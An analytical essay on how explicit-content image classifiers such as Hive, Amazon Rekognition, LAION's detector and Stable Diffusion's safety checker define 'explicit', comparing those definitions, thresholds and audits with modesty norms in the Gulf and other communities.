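# Whose definition of explicit content safety classifiers encode

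## What an explicit-content classifier does and what modesty norms protect

An explicit-content classifier is a computer model that scores an image for nudity or sexual content, so that other software can block, blur, label or remove the image. Engineers often call it an NSFW ("not safe for work") filter. Social platforms, phone makers and image-generator companies run these classifiers on far more pictures than people could check by hand. Every classifier applies some definition of "explicit". A company may have written that definition down for the people who labelled its images, or the model may have learned it from websites that had already sorted pictures into pornography and everything else.

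Communities also define what is explicit, through modesty norms, which are rules about who may see which parts of a person's body, in what dress and in what company. Many of these rules can be broken without any nudity. A photograph of a Saudi woman's uncovered hair can disgrace her family, but it is an ordinary portrait under a definition based on nudity. Whether filters miss serious harm of this kind depends on how they work and on what the norms protect.

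### From image to score to action

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. A classifier typically condenses the grid into a shorter list, called an embedding, that places images with similar content close together, and then computes a score from it. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) examines three classifiers that compute this score in different ways. The first gives each image five scores between 0 and 1, for neutral pictures, drawings, "sexy" pictures, pornography and hentai (pornographic anime). The second, from LAION, the organisation behind several huge public image datasets, passes the embedding through a small neural network trained on about 242,000 examples and outputs a single score. The third was not trained on any explicit images. It measures how close an image is to 17 unwanted concepts expressed in words, and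 its makers have not revealed the words.

A score does nothing until someone picks a threshold. Write C(I) for the score of image I and t for the threshold. The rule is then

y(I) = 1 if C(I) > t, and 0 otherwise,

where 1 means "treat as explicit". Two kinds of error follow. A false positive is an acceptable image that the system flags, and a false negative is a harmful image that it passes. Neither error exists until someone has decided which images really are explicit. Those decisions, the labels that engineers treat as correct, are the ground truth.

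Suppose a classifier gives eight pictures the invented scores below, and the definition in force counts only nudity in photographs of real people.

| Picture | Score | Explicit by the definition? | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic photograph | 0.96 | yes | flagged | flagged |
| Marble nude in a museum | 0.74 | no | false positive | false positive |
| Nude in dim light | 0.61 | yes | false negative | flagged |
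| Woman in a bikini | 0.48 | no | passed | false positive |
| Tightly cropped nude | 0.35 | yes | false negative | flagged |
| Man eating a sausage | 0.25 | no | passed | false positive |
| Woman in evening dress at a wedding party | 0.03 | no | passed | passed |
| Mountain lake | 0.01 | no | passed | passed |

At 0.7 the system wrongly flags one of the five acceptable pictures and misses two of the three explicit ones. At 0.2 it misses nothing and wrongly flags three. Which setting is better depends on which mistake costs more. (The sausage is realistic: Leu and colleagues found that the classifier with the 17 concepts flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts.)

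If the definition changes so that a woman's uncovered hair counts as private, the wedding picture becomes a false negative at both thresholds. An operator could catch it by lowering the threshold to 0.02, but that would block every picture except the lake. Changing the threshold only makes the filter stricter or looser about what it already measures.

Thresholds used in practice vary about as much as the ones in the table. Leu and colleagues ran LAION's classifier at 0.7. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a paper on image generators, filtered a LAION dataset at 0.2 on the safety score that comes with the data, a threshold it described as conservative. Over 90% of the images still scored below it. False negatives are much harder to count than false positives. Leu and colleagues reported only false positives, because they had no reliable labelled collection of explicit images and saw ethical problems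 in downloading and keeping one.

### Where the filters sit

Some developers use classifiers to clean the data that image generators learn from, before any user is involved. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe in *MONET* how they cleaned a pool of 121.1 million images. They first dropped pictures that an earlier safety review of LAION's data had flagged. Then they ran three classifiers and deleted any image that at least one flagged, which removed another 1.19 million. They chose this rule to keep false negatives low and accepted some extra false positives. When they sorted images by score, the content changed gradually from safe to explicit, with no obvious place for a threshold. The images near one classifier's threshold were mostly mild or harmless, typically nude sculptures and paintings.

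The choice of classifier can matter as much as the threshold. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) reports that one safety model marked 1.2% of 7.94 million training images as unsafe, while discarding every image that any of four models flagged removed 14.7%. These figures include violence, weapons and other harms, so they don't exactly measure disagreement about nudity.

Image generators also check what they produce. A widely used version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, compared each finished picture with the 17 secret concepts and returned a black square if it matched one. Current systems add more checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks the request, followed by a monitor that checks any uploaded picture and then the finished image. The monitor is a model that reasons about the company's content policy instead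 of only producing a score. OpenAI tested the system on prompts designed to provoke forbidden sexual images. With one of the two new models, 0.52% of these prompts produced a forbidden image that the safeguards would have let through. This false negative rate is measured against OpenAI's policy, and a different policy would give a different rate.

Social platforms can remove a post with a high score, hide it behind a warning or send it to a human moderator. Search engines also filter results. Google's SafeSearch setting, for example, blurs or hides explicit pictures. On phones, Apple's Communication Safety feature, on by default for users under 18, blurs nude photographs that a child receives and warns the child before they send one. The analysis happens on the device. 404 Media's *Apple's iMessage Scanning Flagged a Video of My Friend's Dog as Nudity* describes one of its mistakes, a blurred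 video of a dog on its back with its nipples showing. Google has a comparable warning on Android, and *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports signs that the company will extend it to pictures that users pick for other apps.

In June 2026 the British government said it expected phones to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images in the camera, messaging apps, search and file sharing (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, of 8 September, the culture secretary judged the companies' progress too small and committed the government to a law. The Next Web's *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (2026) mentions a non-religious objection to such blocking, which is that some people have good reason to send a nude picture, for instance to a doctor. A filter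 that blocks such a picture has classified it correctly, but it fails because it cannot take account of who the recipient is, which modesty norms depend on.

### Awrah, hurma and the mahram rule

For *Privacy & Social Media in the Context of the Arab Gulf*, Abokhodair and Vieweg (2016) interviewed 33 citizens of Saudi Arabia and Qatar, 22 of them women, and used a few Arabic terms to explain what they heard. *Awrah* means the intimate parts of the body that a person must cover. What counts as *awrah* depends on the situation and on how conservative the family is. For women in the Gulf, it can include the hair, arms and legs, and in some cases the face. *Hurma* is the inviolability of what is *awrah*. The word applies to anything that nobody may look at or obtain without permission, and also to a woman, a home, a mosque or a holy month. The Quranic rule that visitors ask permission before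 entering a house protects the sanctity of the home and of the bodies inside it.

Whether a woman covers depends on who is present. She wears the veil before men who are not close relatives. She may take it off among women and before her *mahrams*, who are her husband and the male relatives she may not marry, such as her father, brothers and sons. *Privacy and Twitter in Qatar* (Abokhodair, Abbar and colleagues, 2016), a study of some 18,000 posts that mention privacy, counts single-sex gatherings as a separate domain of privacy, alongside the home and the individual body. The formula for the classifier had one input, the image, but the mahram rule needs at least two more, the viewer's relation to the woman and the permission she gave.

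People in the Gulf also apply these rules to photographs and videos. One man told Abokhodair and Vieweg that his sisters hide their phones from him when they open Snapchat videos so he doesn't see their friends unveiled. A Saudi student abroad appeared without a veil in her university's promotional video. Someone tagged her by name, and people in her home town found the video and told her mother. Another man deactivated his Facebook account for about six months after a friend "liked" a family picture that included his sister.

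In such cases the family is defending its honour, *'ird*, which every member upholds and any member can damage. Vieweg told MediaShift (2017) that a leaked nude in the West would have no repercussions for the victim's cousins, whereas in the Gulf a leaked picture can give a woman's sisters a bad reputation and expose her brothers to their friends' ridicule. The contrast is slightly overstated, since many families outside the Gulf also suffer when a nude photograph leaks, but the damage does seem to spread to more relatives in the Gulf.

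People in the Gulf also disagree with one another. The man whose sisters hide their phones does not personally mind if they uncover on trips abroad, but he would still tell them not to post such a picture, because "everyone else will mind it". One woman saw nothing wrong with being a public person online, and another complained that society forces privacy on women. Schools of Islamic thought differ over which parts of the body to cover. Abokhodair and Vieweg describe the case of the man who left Facebook inconsistently, writing at one point that his sister's exposed awrah was her face and at another that a picture of her in a hijab would have caused no trouble. Their participants had all been to college and spoke English, most had spent time abroad, and the researchers expect them to be more open-minded than many compatriots. Because of this sample, and because the interviews date from 2014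 and 2015, they are poor evidence of how many people hold these norms today, though they are good evidence of how the norms work.

### Modesty outside Islam

Strict modesty is not unique to Muslims. Among Haredi Jews, the most traditional of the Orthodox, married women cover their hair, and many Haredi newspapers print no photographs of women. In 2011 a Brooklyn weekly, *Di Tzeitung*, removed Hillary Clinton from the White House photograph of the night of the bin Laden raid. Clinton was wearing a jacket with long sleeves, but the paper objected to printing any woman's picture, however she was dressed. Some Orthodox women campaign against the practice and argue that it erases them from public life.

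In parts of northern India, married Hindu women cover their head and face with a cloth, the *ghunghat*, in front of their husband's older male relatives. A bride may veil in front of her father-in-law but go bare-faced in the village where she grew up. Under the Islamic rule, a father-in-law is a mahram, so a Muslim woman may unveil in front of him. Both customs would count as "conservative", but they differ on whether a woman must veil before her father-in-law. Gandhi spoke against the seclusion and veiling of women in the 1920s, and families still disagree about the practice.

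### Harm to the viewer and harm to the person shown

The word "exposure" covers both harm to someone who sees an image without wanting to and harm to the person in the image because others see it. Apple's *Learn more about online safety* gives separate advice for each. It explains how to block someone who sends unwanted pictures, and it tells people who are thinking of sending a nude picture that "you lose control over it" once it is shared.

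Apple's nudity warnings protect both the viewer and the person pictured. For adults, Sensitive Content Warning blurs incoming nudity until the recipient chooses to look, mainly for the recipient's own sake. The child version also intervenes when the child is about to send a picture, and there the person at risk is usually the one in it. MacRumors recorded the text of an early version from 2021, which described sensitive images as showing "body parts that are usually covered by underwear or bathing suits" and added that the person in the photograph might not want it seen.

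One nudity score can serve to protect both viewers and the people shown as long as the pictures that upset viewers are mostly the same ones that ruin the people in them, but the overlap is never complete. Pornography that adults made and published willingly can distress a viewer and do its performers no harm. Stricter modesty norms create more cases of the opposite kind, in which a picture that would upset hardly anyone can still ruin the woman in it. Abokhodair and colleagues note that the Islamic rule also requires people to lower their gaze when someone else's awrah is exposed, so the viewer owes a duty to the person shown. A blur that any recipient can remove with a tap does very little to protect that person.

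The wedding picture in the table was taken at a women-only party in Riyadh, where a guest photographed her cousin dancing in a sleeveless dress with her hair loose. In public the cousin covers her hair and wears an abaya, a loose robe. She likes the picture and sends it to her sisters, and her family doesn't object. If it reaches her brother's friends, though, her relatives may treat it as a violation of the household. A stranger in Lisbon would see a woman enjoying a party, but a stranger in Riyadh who knows her surname could use the picture against her. Abokhodair and Vieweg report that women fear blackmail with their photographs, and they list marriage prospects and careers among the things that a misdirected image can damage.

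A nudity filter has no reason to flag the picture, which shows nothing that a bathing suit would cover. A badly trained filter might flag it because of the woman's face, but it would then also block the copy she sends to her sisters. Otherwise the picture scores 0.03 whether she sends it to her sisters or a man she has never met sends it to her brother's office.

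## What commercial labelling guidelines count as explicit

A filter that gives the wedding picture a score of 0.03 is probably working as its makers intended. Hive, an American company that sells image moderation to other businesses, publishes descriptions of what each of its categories covers. Hive's *Visual Moderation* calls these descriptions "ground truth definitions" and explains a score as the model's certainty that an image meets one of them. A nudity score of 0.97 therefore means that the picture very probably fits Hive's definition of nudity. The score does not measure whether that definition is right, and Hive tells its customers to decide for themselves which classes to act on.

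### Hive's three main classes

Hive's model classifies each picture using many independent parts called heads. Each head covers one question and scores the possible answers, called classes, so that the scores add up to 1. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026), an audit of a Hive customer, counts 54 heads with 128 classes. Nearly half of them, 26 heads with 59 classes, concern sexual content.

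The main head sorts every image into `general_nsfw` (explicit), `general_suggestive` or a third class that Hive describes as clean. The explicit class covers visible genitals, buttocks and female nipples, full nudity even when the pose hides those parts, sex acts, sex toys, and textbook drawings of genitals. The suggestive class covers milder images that "can be considered sexually suggestive or inappropriate", though Hive doesn't specify by whom. It includes people wearing only underwear or swimwear, breasts with the nipples covered, groping over clothes, and shirtless men. Everything else is clean, including borderline cases that Hive names, such as leggings and yoga pants, kisses without tongue, naked babies and toddlers, undressed mannequins, and frames from pornographic films that show no nudity or sex.

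Small differences can move a picture from one class to another. A woman's nipple that shows through mesh makes the image explicit, while the outline of a nipple under opaque cloth makes it only suggestive. A man's bare nipples are at most suggestive. A kiss is clean unless a tongue is visible, but if either person is naked it counts as sexual activity. The explicit list includes "buttocks" and the suggestive list includes "butt cheeks". A note elsewhere implies that the difference is whether they are completely visible, but a labeller would still sometimes have to guess.

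Hive also prints a drawing of the body coloured like a heat-map. If a picture shows only green areas, nobody should flag it. If it shows yellow areas as well, it is suggestive, and any visible red area makes it explicit. Write c(r) for the colour of body region r, with green as 0, yellow as 1 and red as 2. The nudity part of the definition is then

class of image I = the largest c(r) among the regions r visible in I.

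Collages also take the class of their most explicit picture. The method could serve some other norms: a stricter community could mark a woman's hair red on the map without changing the formula. The map could not express the mahram rule, though, because c(r) doesn't depend on who is looking.

The clean list suggests that Hive is looking for sexual content and uses bare skin as a sign of it. A naked toddler is classed as clean and a person in a bikini as suggestive, even though the toddler shows more skin. The definition isn't especially permissive by Western standards, since it flags ordinary swimwear at a pool and puts a topless sunbather in the same class as pornography. But much of what the Gulf families in Abokhodair and Vieweg's interviews wanted to protect has little to do with sex.

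### The narrower heads, and four photographs

Besides the main head, Hive offers heads for particular garments, body parts and acts. Most of the garment heads classify by type of clothing, so they track exposed skin only loosely. The miniskirt head flags any skirt that ends above mid-thigh, even when leggings cover the wearer's legs, but it does not flag dresses or shorts of any length. The swimwear head covers women in anything from a microbikini to a one-piece suit, and there is no equivalent for men. The cleavage head depends on visible skin, and it counts cleavage in the background of a crowd scene or on a poster, but not in a drawing.

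Hive treats bare midriffs differently for men and women. The shirtless-male head flags a man in a crop top if his navel shows. No head lists a woman's bare midriff, and the bra head specifically excludes crop tops, so these labels would not help someone enforce a dress code against women showing their midriffs.

The table applies Hive's written definitions to four described photographs to show how the definitions combine. The first shows a shirtless man running a marathon in shorts, and the second shows a woman running it in shorts and a sports bra. In the third, a woman in leggings and a long-sleeved top gets a kiss on the cheek from a male colleague. The fourth is the picture from the women-only wedding party in Riyadh, with the cousin's hair loose and her arms bare. The actual model's scores could differ from the table.

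| Photograph | Main head | Narrower heads that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Male runner without a shirt | suggestive | shirtless male, sportswear bottoms |
| Female runner in a sports bra | suggestive | female underwear, sports bra, sportswear bottoms |
| Woman in leggings, kissed on the cheek | clean | sportswear bottoms, kissing |
| Cousin at the wedding party | clean | none, unless the dress is low-cut |

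Hive's guidelines contradict each other on the picture of the female runner. For its sports-bra head, Hive describes such garments as acceptable to wear in public without another layer. But its underwear head counts a visible sports bra as underwear, and its suggestive class includes anything that scores highly as underwear. The wedding picture could do the most damage of the four, yet it is the only one that triggers nothing.

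### Amazon's categories and SafeVision's "Sexy" class

Amazon's image-recognition service, Rekognition, divides sexual content in much the same way. A slide deck from AWS (2023), Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists two top-level categories, "Explicit Nudity" and "Suggestive", each with six subcategories. The table lists them beside Hive's classes. Amazon's column is based on the category names, which are less precise than written definitions.

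| Body part, dress or act | Hive's main head | Hive's separate head | Amazon Rekognition, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual activity | explicit | yes | Explicit Nudity |
| Sex toys | explicit | yes | Explicit Nudity |
| Man's bare chest | suggestive | yes | Suggestive |
| Woman in swimwear | suggestive | yes | Suggestive |
| Woman in underwear | suggestive | yes | Suggestive |
| Cleavage | suggestive | yes | nearest is Revealing Clothes |
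| Miniskirt | not named | yes | nearest is Revealing Clothes |
| Leggings | clean | yes, with sportswear | not named |
| Kiss without tongue | clean | yes | not named |
| Woman's hair or bare arms | not named as a reason to flag | no | not named |

Amazon has since revised its list. According to AWS, version 7 renamed "Explicit Nudity" to "Explicit" and replaced "Suggestive" with a label for non-explicit nudity of intimate parts. The new wording is more literal. Whether a picture is suggestive depends on the viewer, whereas two people from different countries who agreed on which parts are intimate could probably also agree on whether one is bare.

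*SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a research model that checks images against a written policy, along with a test set of 2,863 images in 15 categories. Four of the categories are "Adult", "Woman Breast", "Sex Organ" and "Sexy". As with Hive, the female breast gets special treatment, and the male chest has no category. "Sexy", like Hive's "suggestive", seems to be for pictures that fall short of nudity. Hive sells "suggestive" as an optional extra, but Xu and colleagues put "Sexy" in the same list of things to catch as violence and self-harm. Applying that label requires a judgement about attraction, and a picture of a woman's uncovered hair may be intensely private without anyone finding it sexy.

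Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, update their policy when their own model misclassified an image whose content no existing category covered. They then filtered the training images against the updated definitions, using the votes of four vision models to decide which images to keep, and repeated the cycle until the results stopped improving. People still did some of the work, including labelling the 2,863 test images by hand. But parts of the resulting definition have no human author, so nobody could be asked why those parts count some content as explicit and not other content.

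### What no class names

Hive's documentation mentions hair, necks and arms. The only hair in its sexual-content definitions is pubic hair. The neck appears as an example of a place where one person might lick another. Bare arms are on a list of things that do not indicate sexual intent, so long as the picture isn't pornographic. Arms also appear in the entry on negligees, which exempts "conservative nightgowns" and describes them as covering the arms and legs. So Hive knew that some people consider covered arms modest, and used that idea to decide which nightgowns to exempt.

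Hive's guidelines also don't account for whom a person is pictured with. They treat people who hug, or who lie asleep in the same bed, as showing no sexual intent. This is sensible for Hive's purposes, since it avoids flagging photographs of families and friends. But a photograph of an unmarried woman asleep next to a man could ruin her in a family that guards its honour closely, while the same photograph of a married couple would be harmless if they agreed to share it. No amount of labelling could teach a model to tell these cases apart, because the image doesn't show whether the couple is married. The omission therefore reflects the limits of image classifiers more than Hive's values.

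Religious dress is different because it is visible in an image. Hive has a head for religious icons, but the list of other attributes in Hive's *Visual Moderation* restricts it to human-like figures such as Mary, Ganesha or Moses and excludes worshippers, religious books and present-day clergy. *Religious Content Detection*, from Hive's competitor Sightengine, describes a trial version of a broader detector, which responds to religious clothing that is prominent in the image. It returns a single probability for all kinds of religious content.

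Such a detector would give the opposite of the scores needed to protect a woman who covers. It would give a high score to a portrait of her in her hijab and a low score to a picture of her with it off. Reversing the scores wouldn't help, because a leaked picture of her uncovered and a passport photograph of a woman who has never covered would both get low scores. To recognise that a woman has taken something off, a system needs information about what that woman normally wears in public.

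### How far a stricter customer could get

The case against blaming the guidelines is that customers can choose what to flag. Hive's three main classes are only defaults, and Hive says repeatedly in its documentation that platforms differ. The overview in Hive's *Visual Moderation* suggests first flagging scores above 0.9, then adjusting each class to the customer's needs. AWS advertises its categories as a way to write separate rules for different countries, audiences and even times of day. On this view, a company in Riyadh that finds the defaults too loose only has to select more categories.

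The company could block any image that scores above 0.9 on any of the labels explicit, suggestive, cleavage, miniskirt, bodysuit, sports bra, sportswear bottoms or kissing. That rule would remove images of swimwear, low necklines, shorts, leggings and kisses on the cheek, including three of the four photographs. For a service that mainly wants to spare its viewers images they find immodest, this may be a real improvement, and no one would have to train a new model.

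The combined rule would misclassify some pictures because its categories are crude. The sportswear head applies to both men and women, so using it to block women's leggings would also block most football matches. The kissing head includes kisses on the forehead, so it would block a picture of a man greeting his elderly mother that way. Short dresses and women's bare midriffs would still get through unless another head flagged them. Errors from separate heads can also add up. If each of eight heads wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary pictures, the combined rule would wrongly flag between 1% of them, if the heads always erred on the same pictures, and 8%, if they never did.

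Exceptions are clumsy as well. Hive explains how a platform that tolerates swimwear can use the swimwear head to let such pictures through. With S for the suggestive score and W for the swimwear score, the rule is

flag I if S(I) > 0.9, unless W(I) > 0.9 as well.

Both scores describe the whole image, so an exception meant to permit swimwear also permits other suggestive content in the same picture. If a woman at a pool wears a bikini and a man beside her is groping another guest over her clothes, both scores are high and the exception allows the picture.

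Behind these awkward cases is a limit that no setting removes. Whatever rule a customer builds, it is some function f of the scores that the heads produce:

y(I) = f(h₁(I), h₂(I), …, hₙ(I)).

If two pictures get the same score from every head, every possible f gives them the same result. Hive's definitions don't distinguish a portrait of a woman in a hijab from one of her in the same pose and the same long-sleeved dress with her hair uncovered. The customer can combine the heads strictly or loosely, but can only use distinctions that Hive had already paid people to label.

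A determined customer could add a missing distinction. AWS offers a tool for training custom moderation models, and a detector for uncovered hair would not be hard to build with labelled pictures. Custom training answers the objection about missing classes better than the menu does. But without separate information about which women had a reason to object, the new detector would still flag either every bareheaded woman or none.

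Customers can also use the same controls to loosen a filter. Cloudinary, which stores and processes images for other companies, lets its clients set a separate threshold for each of Amazon's categories. Its worked example uses a default threshold of 0.5, raises it to 0.7 for explicit nudity and 0.85 for women in swimwear or underwear, and switches off "Revealing Clothes". Hive likewise notes that many customers do not moderate on its most specific classes individually, and says that three other classes would be enough to capture explicit content. Vendors write these examples for clients who find the defaults too prudish, though other clients may use the controls to make a filter stricter.

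### How Hive's definition reaches Bluesky's users

Bluesky, a social network that grew to 41 million accounts in 2025, shows how much of a vendor's definition reaches ordinary users. Bluesky (2026) reports that it sends every uploaded image and video to Hive and converts the results into its own labels. Automated systems applied 95% of all its labels in 2025. Moderators applied only 1% of the 10.8 million labels for adult content and 3% of the 3.4 million for suggestive content. Singh and colleagues, who collected the public record of these labels, found that half of the "porn" labels arrived within 5.5 seconds of the post, too quickly for a person to have reviewed the image.

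The conversion follows a short list of rules that Bluesky published as open-source code. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main conditions. The software checks for the three labels in the order shown, and the last column gives what happens to a labelled post under the default settings.

| Bluesky's label | Hive classes that can trigger it | Default treatment |
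|---|---|---|
| Porn | sexual activity, realistic nudity, sexual contact with animals | hidden |
| Sexual | hidden or implied sexual activity, sex toys, male or female underwear | warning |
| Nudity | male nudity, female nudity, undressed | shown |

Bluesky's rules use only 16 of Hive's 128 classes. They leave out the entire suggestive class, along with cleavage, women's swimwear and shirtless men. Bluesky uses "suggestive" as the public name for its "sexual" label, but that label covers different pictures from Hive's suggestive class. For example, Bluesky doesn't label pictures of bikinis, which Hive classes as suggestive.

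Three of the four photographs would appear on Bluesky without a label. The woman at the marathon is wearing a sports bra, which meets Hive's definition of underwear. If her picture's underwear score reached 0.98, the threshold that Singh and colleagues give, Bluesky would label it "sexual" and cover it with a warning. The shirtless man running beside her would get no label. Under the rules of the AT Protocol, the technical standard Bluesky runs on, a "sexual" label also restricts an image to adults who have switched on adult content, while a "nudity" label does not. Bluesky probably didn't intend to treat female runners this way. More likely, someone at Hive included sports bras in a list of underwear, and someone at Bluesky wrote a sensible-looking rule about underwear, without either having the other's text in mind.

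The code dates from April 2024, and Bluesky may have changed its rules since. To check, Singh and colleagues ran 336 images that Bluesky had labelled in 2025 through Hive and the published rules, which flagged 311 of them. This suggests the rules still described the system fairly well, though it can't confirm each threshold.

They then looked for images that the system misses. For each of the 336, they searched 40 million posts for the most similar one without a label. Neither Bluesky nor the published rules had flagged 289 of these matches, and two members of the team independently judged 36 of the 289 unsafe. In 22 cases, a relevant Hive score was below its threshold. In the other 14, Hive had given high scores to classes that no rule uses, most often the suggestive and cleavage classes.

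Singh and colleagues call the 14 a blind spot, but they could also reflect a policy, since Bluesky permits adult content and may have left cleavage out on purpose. The judges worked from Bluesky's own short descriptions of its labels, so the result shows that the rules catch less than those descriptions cover. It provides no evidence about images the descriptions leave out, such as the wedding picture, which a judge following them has no reason to mark as a miss.

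Bluesky runs extra labelling services for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to carry out legal demands, and these apply automatically to people who connect from those countries. Singh and colleagues found that the Turkish service had issued 31 labels, all of which only hid a post or an account, and that the Indian service had issued none. A user in Istanbul therefore gets the same definition of "sexual" as a user in Ohio. Anyone can set up an independent labelling service with different standards, but users have to find it and subscribe, whereas Bluesky builds its own moderation into the app.

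Majumdar and colleagues also used Hive's wording when they instructed general-purpose AI models from other companies to judge posts by Bluesky's policy. Bluesky's detailed rules for moderators are not public, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet, a language model, turn Hive's descriptions of the classes Bluesky uses into policy points. Hive had written those descriptions for the people who label its training images, a workforce it put at more than five million contributors. The models' decisions on Bluesky posts came closer to the researchers' own labels when the instructions included these details.

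## What open classifiers learned from web images

Hive publishes its definitions, so anyone can read them and object. Researchers and developers of image generators often use free classifiers instead, most of which have at most a line or two of written definition. Outsiders have to work out what such a classifier counts as explicit from where its training images came from, how its code reaches a decision and what it gets wrong. The three classifiers that Leu and colleagues audited in 2024 got their definitions from Reddit forums, a partly hand-labelled sample of web images, and 17 concepts that the makers never named.

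### Labels from Reddit forums

One of the three is a convolutional network, which scans an image for small patterns, such as edges and textures, and combines them into larger shapes. Its training images came from alex000kim's *NSFW Data Scraper* (2019), a set of scripts by Alexander Kim, a data scientist in Montreal. Kim listed web addresses, mostly Reddit forums, for each of the five classes the network scores. The scripts download the images posted there and label each one with the class of the list it came from, so nobody has to review them individually. Kim calls the classes "loosely defined" and warns users that the data are noisy.

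In Kim's collection, a picture counts as pornography because somebody posted it in a pornographic forum and the moderators left it up. The posters and moderators were choosing pictures for an audience that wanted to see them. They had no reason to ask who else might object, and often couldn't know whether the person in the picture had agreed. Kim's own judgement shaped the choice of forums and the one-line descriptions of the classes. The "sexy" class is for sexually explicit pictures short of pornography, with nude photos, Playboy and bikinis as examples. In January 2019, according to Synced's *NSFW Dataset Removes Humans From Content Review* (2019), the collection held over 220,000 images and the examples also included beach volleyball. Kim has since removed volleyball from the description, but this doesn't remove volleyball pictures from the forums.

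Gant Laborde (user name gantman) trained the network and reports 93% accuracy in *NSFW Detection Machine Learning Model*. Kim got 91% with another network. Kim's scripts create a test set by moving 2,000 random images per class out of the same download, so such figures measure how often a network's labels match the forums', and a network scores higher if it also reproduces the forums' quirks.

The class boundaries can also leave nude images unflagged. Leu and colleagues flagged an image only if its pornography score was above 0.7. Kim's descriptions place a Playboy nude with the bikinis in "sexy", so a network that made no mistakes would not flag it. Hive would classify the same picture as explicit. Many datasets have such an in-between class. *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023) uses three collections of labelled images, two of which have a class called "sexy".

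### CLIP embeddings and LAION's classifier

The other two classifiers use CLIP, an OpenAI model made up of two networks. One turns an image into an embedding, and the other turns text into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images paired with English text, adjusting the networks so that an image and its own text got similar embeddings and mismatched pairs got dissimilar ones. OpenAI has not released those pairs, as Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) point out in *Who's in and who's out?*, a study of how developers filter training data.

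Engineers measure the similarity of two embeddings u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of their vector lengths. If u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. If v = (−4, 3) instead, the cosine is 0. The embeddings in LAION's classifier each have 768 numbers, but the calculation is the same.

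CLIP can sort pictures without any labelled examples because it represents images and text in the same space. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced LAION's largest dataset, describes the usual method. An engineer writes a few phrases for each class, averages their embeddings, and assigns each image to the class whose average has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. The images classed as "nude" therefore depend on which pictures people on the English-language web paired with that word. Their captions probably contain very little about norms such as who is allowed to see a woman's hair.

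LAION trained its own classifier on labelled examples. The classifier receives an image's CLIP embedding, not the image itself, so it must give two images with the same embedding the same score. Schuhmann (2022), in *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, describes the training examples as "not fully manually annotated" and warns against using them as a test set for that reason. Leu and colleagues found no account of how LAION chose the examples.

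*Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) reports that the classifier was right 96.1% of the time on LAION's separate test set of 3,000 hand-labelled images, and LAION recommended a threshold of 0.5 for removing the most explicit images. Schuhmann's description does not include the rules that the annotators followed, so the 96.1% measures agreement with unnamed people whose standard is unknown. The classifier is still in use. NVIDIA's *image.classifiers.nsfw*, part of the documentation for its data-cleaning software, presents it as a way to find "sexually explicit material" and refers readers to LAION for details.

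### Stable Diffusion's 17 concepts

The code for Stable Diffusion's checker, which Hugging Face hosts, stores the 17 concepts as embeddings, c₁ to c₁₇, each with its own threshold, t₁ to t₁₇. It also contains three "special care" embeddings with thresholds of their own. If e is the embedding of the finished picture, the rule is

block the picture if cos(e, cᵢ) > tᵢ − a for at least one i,

where a = 0.01 if the picture is too close to any of the three special-care concepts, and a = 0 otherwise. A single match is enough to block a picture, however far it is from the other 16 concepts. Bumblebee, a version of the code for another programming language, uses more readable names, "unsafe" for the 17 concepts and "sensitive" for the three.

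The code gives the concepts only as numbers, so users can't tell why the checker blocked something. Boykis (2022), in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, got a black square after asking for dolphins. The best available explanation was that the picture was close to one of 17 sexually oriented terms. CompVis' official *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* has the phrase "More information needed" under its headings for the developer, the training data and the test results.

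*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023), a paper on making Stable Diffusion produce fewer inappropriate images, did not use the checker because it blocked too many harmless ones. The paper counted nudity as inappropriate only if genitals were exposed, and allowed images that were provocative in other ways. A topless photograph would be allowed under that rule, whereas Hive classifies it as explicit.

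| Classifier | Where the definition came from | Whose judgement it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on scraped images | the forum each image came from | Reddit's posters and moderators, and Kim, who chose the forums |
| LAION's classifier | about 242,000 examples, only some labelled by hand | unnamed annotators, and whatever method labelled the rest |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 17 concepts and their thresholds | whoever chose them, and the people who wrote the web captions behind CLIP |

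Vendors can be more open about whose norm a model follows. Clarifai's *nsfw-clustering* describes a commercial model for grouping pictures that are "not safe for viewing in American workplaces". This standard is also vague, since American workplaces differ, but a customer in Riyadh can at least see that the model is meant to follow an American norm.

### What the 2024 audit found

Leu and colleagues tested the classifiers on pictures they assumed were harmless, so every flag counted as a false positive. They used 11,106 pictures from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a collection gathered automatically from the web, and 11,628 from MSCOCO, a standard research collection. Earlier researchers had recorded the apparent gender and skin tone of the people in both sets, and their apparent age in GCC. For comparison, the team also tested 11,685 pictures with no people in them. The table shows the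 percentage of pictures each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | No people | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on scraped images | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| LAION's classifier | 0.01 | 18.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 1.1 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the audit's best-known result, LAION's classifier flagged women and men in GCC at rates 17.9 percentage points apart, but Stable Diffusion's checker flagged them at almost the same rate in MSCOCO. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Few men were flagged, and many of them had features that people associate with women.

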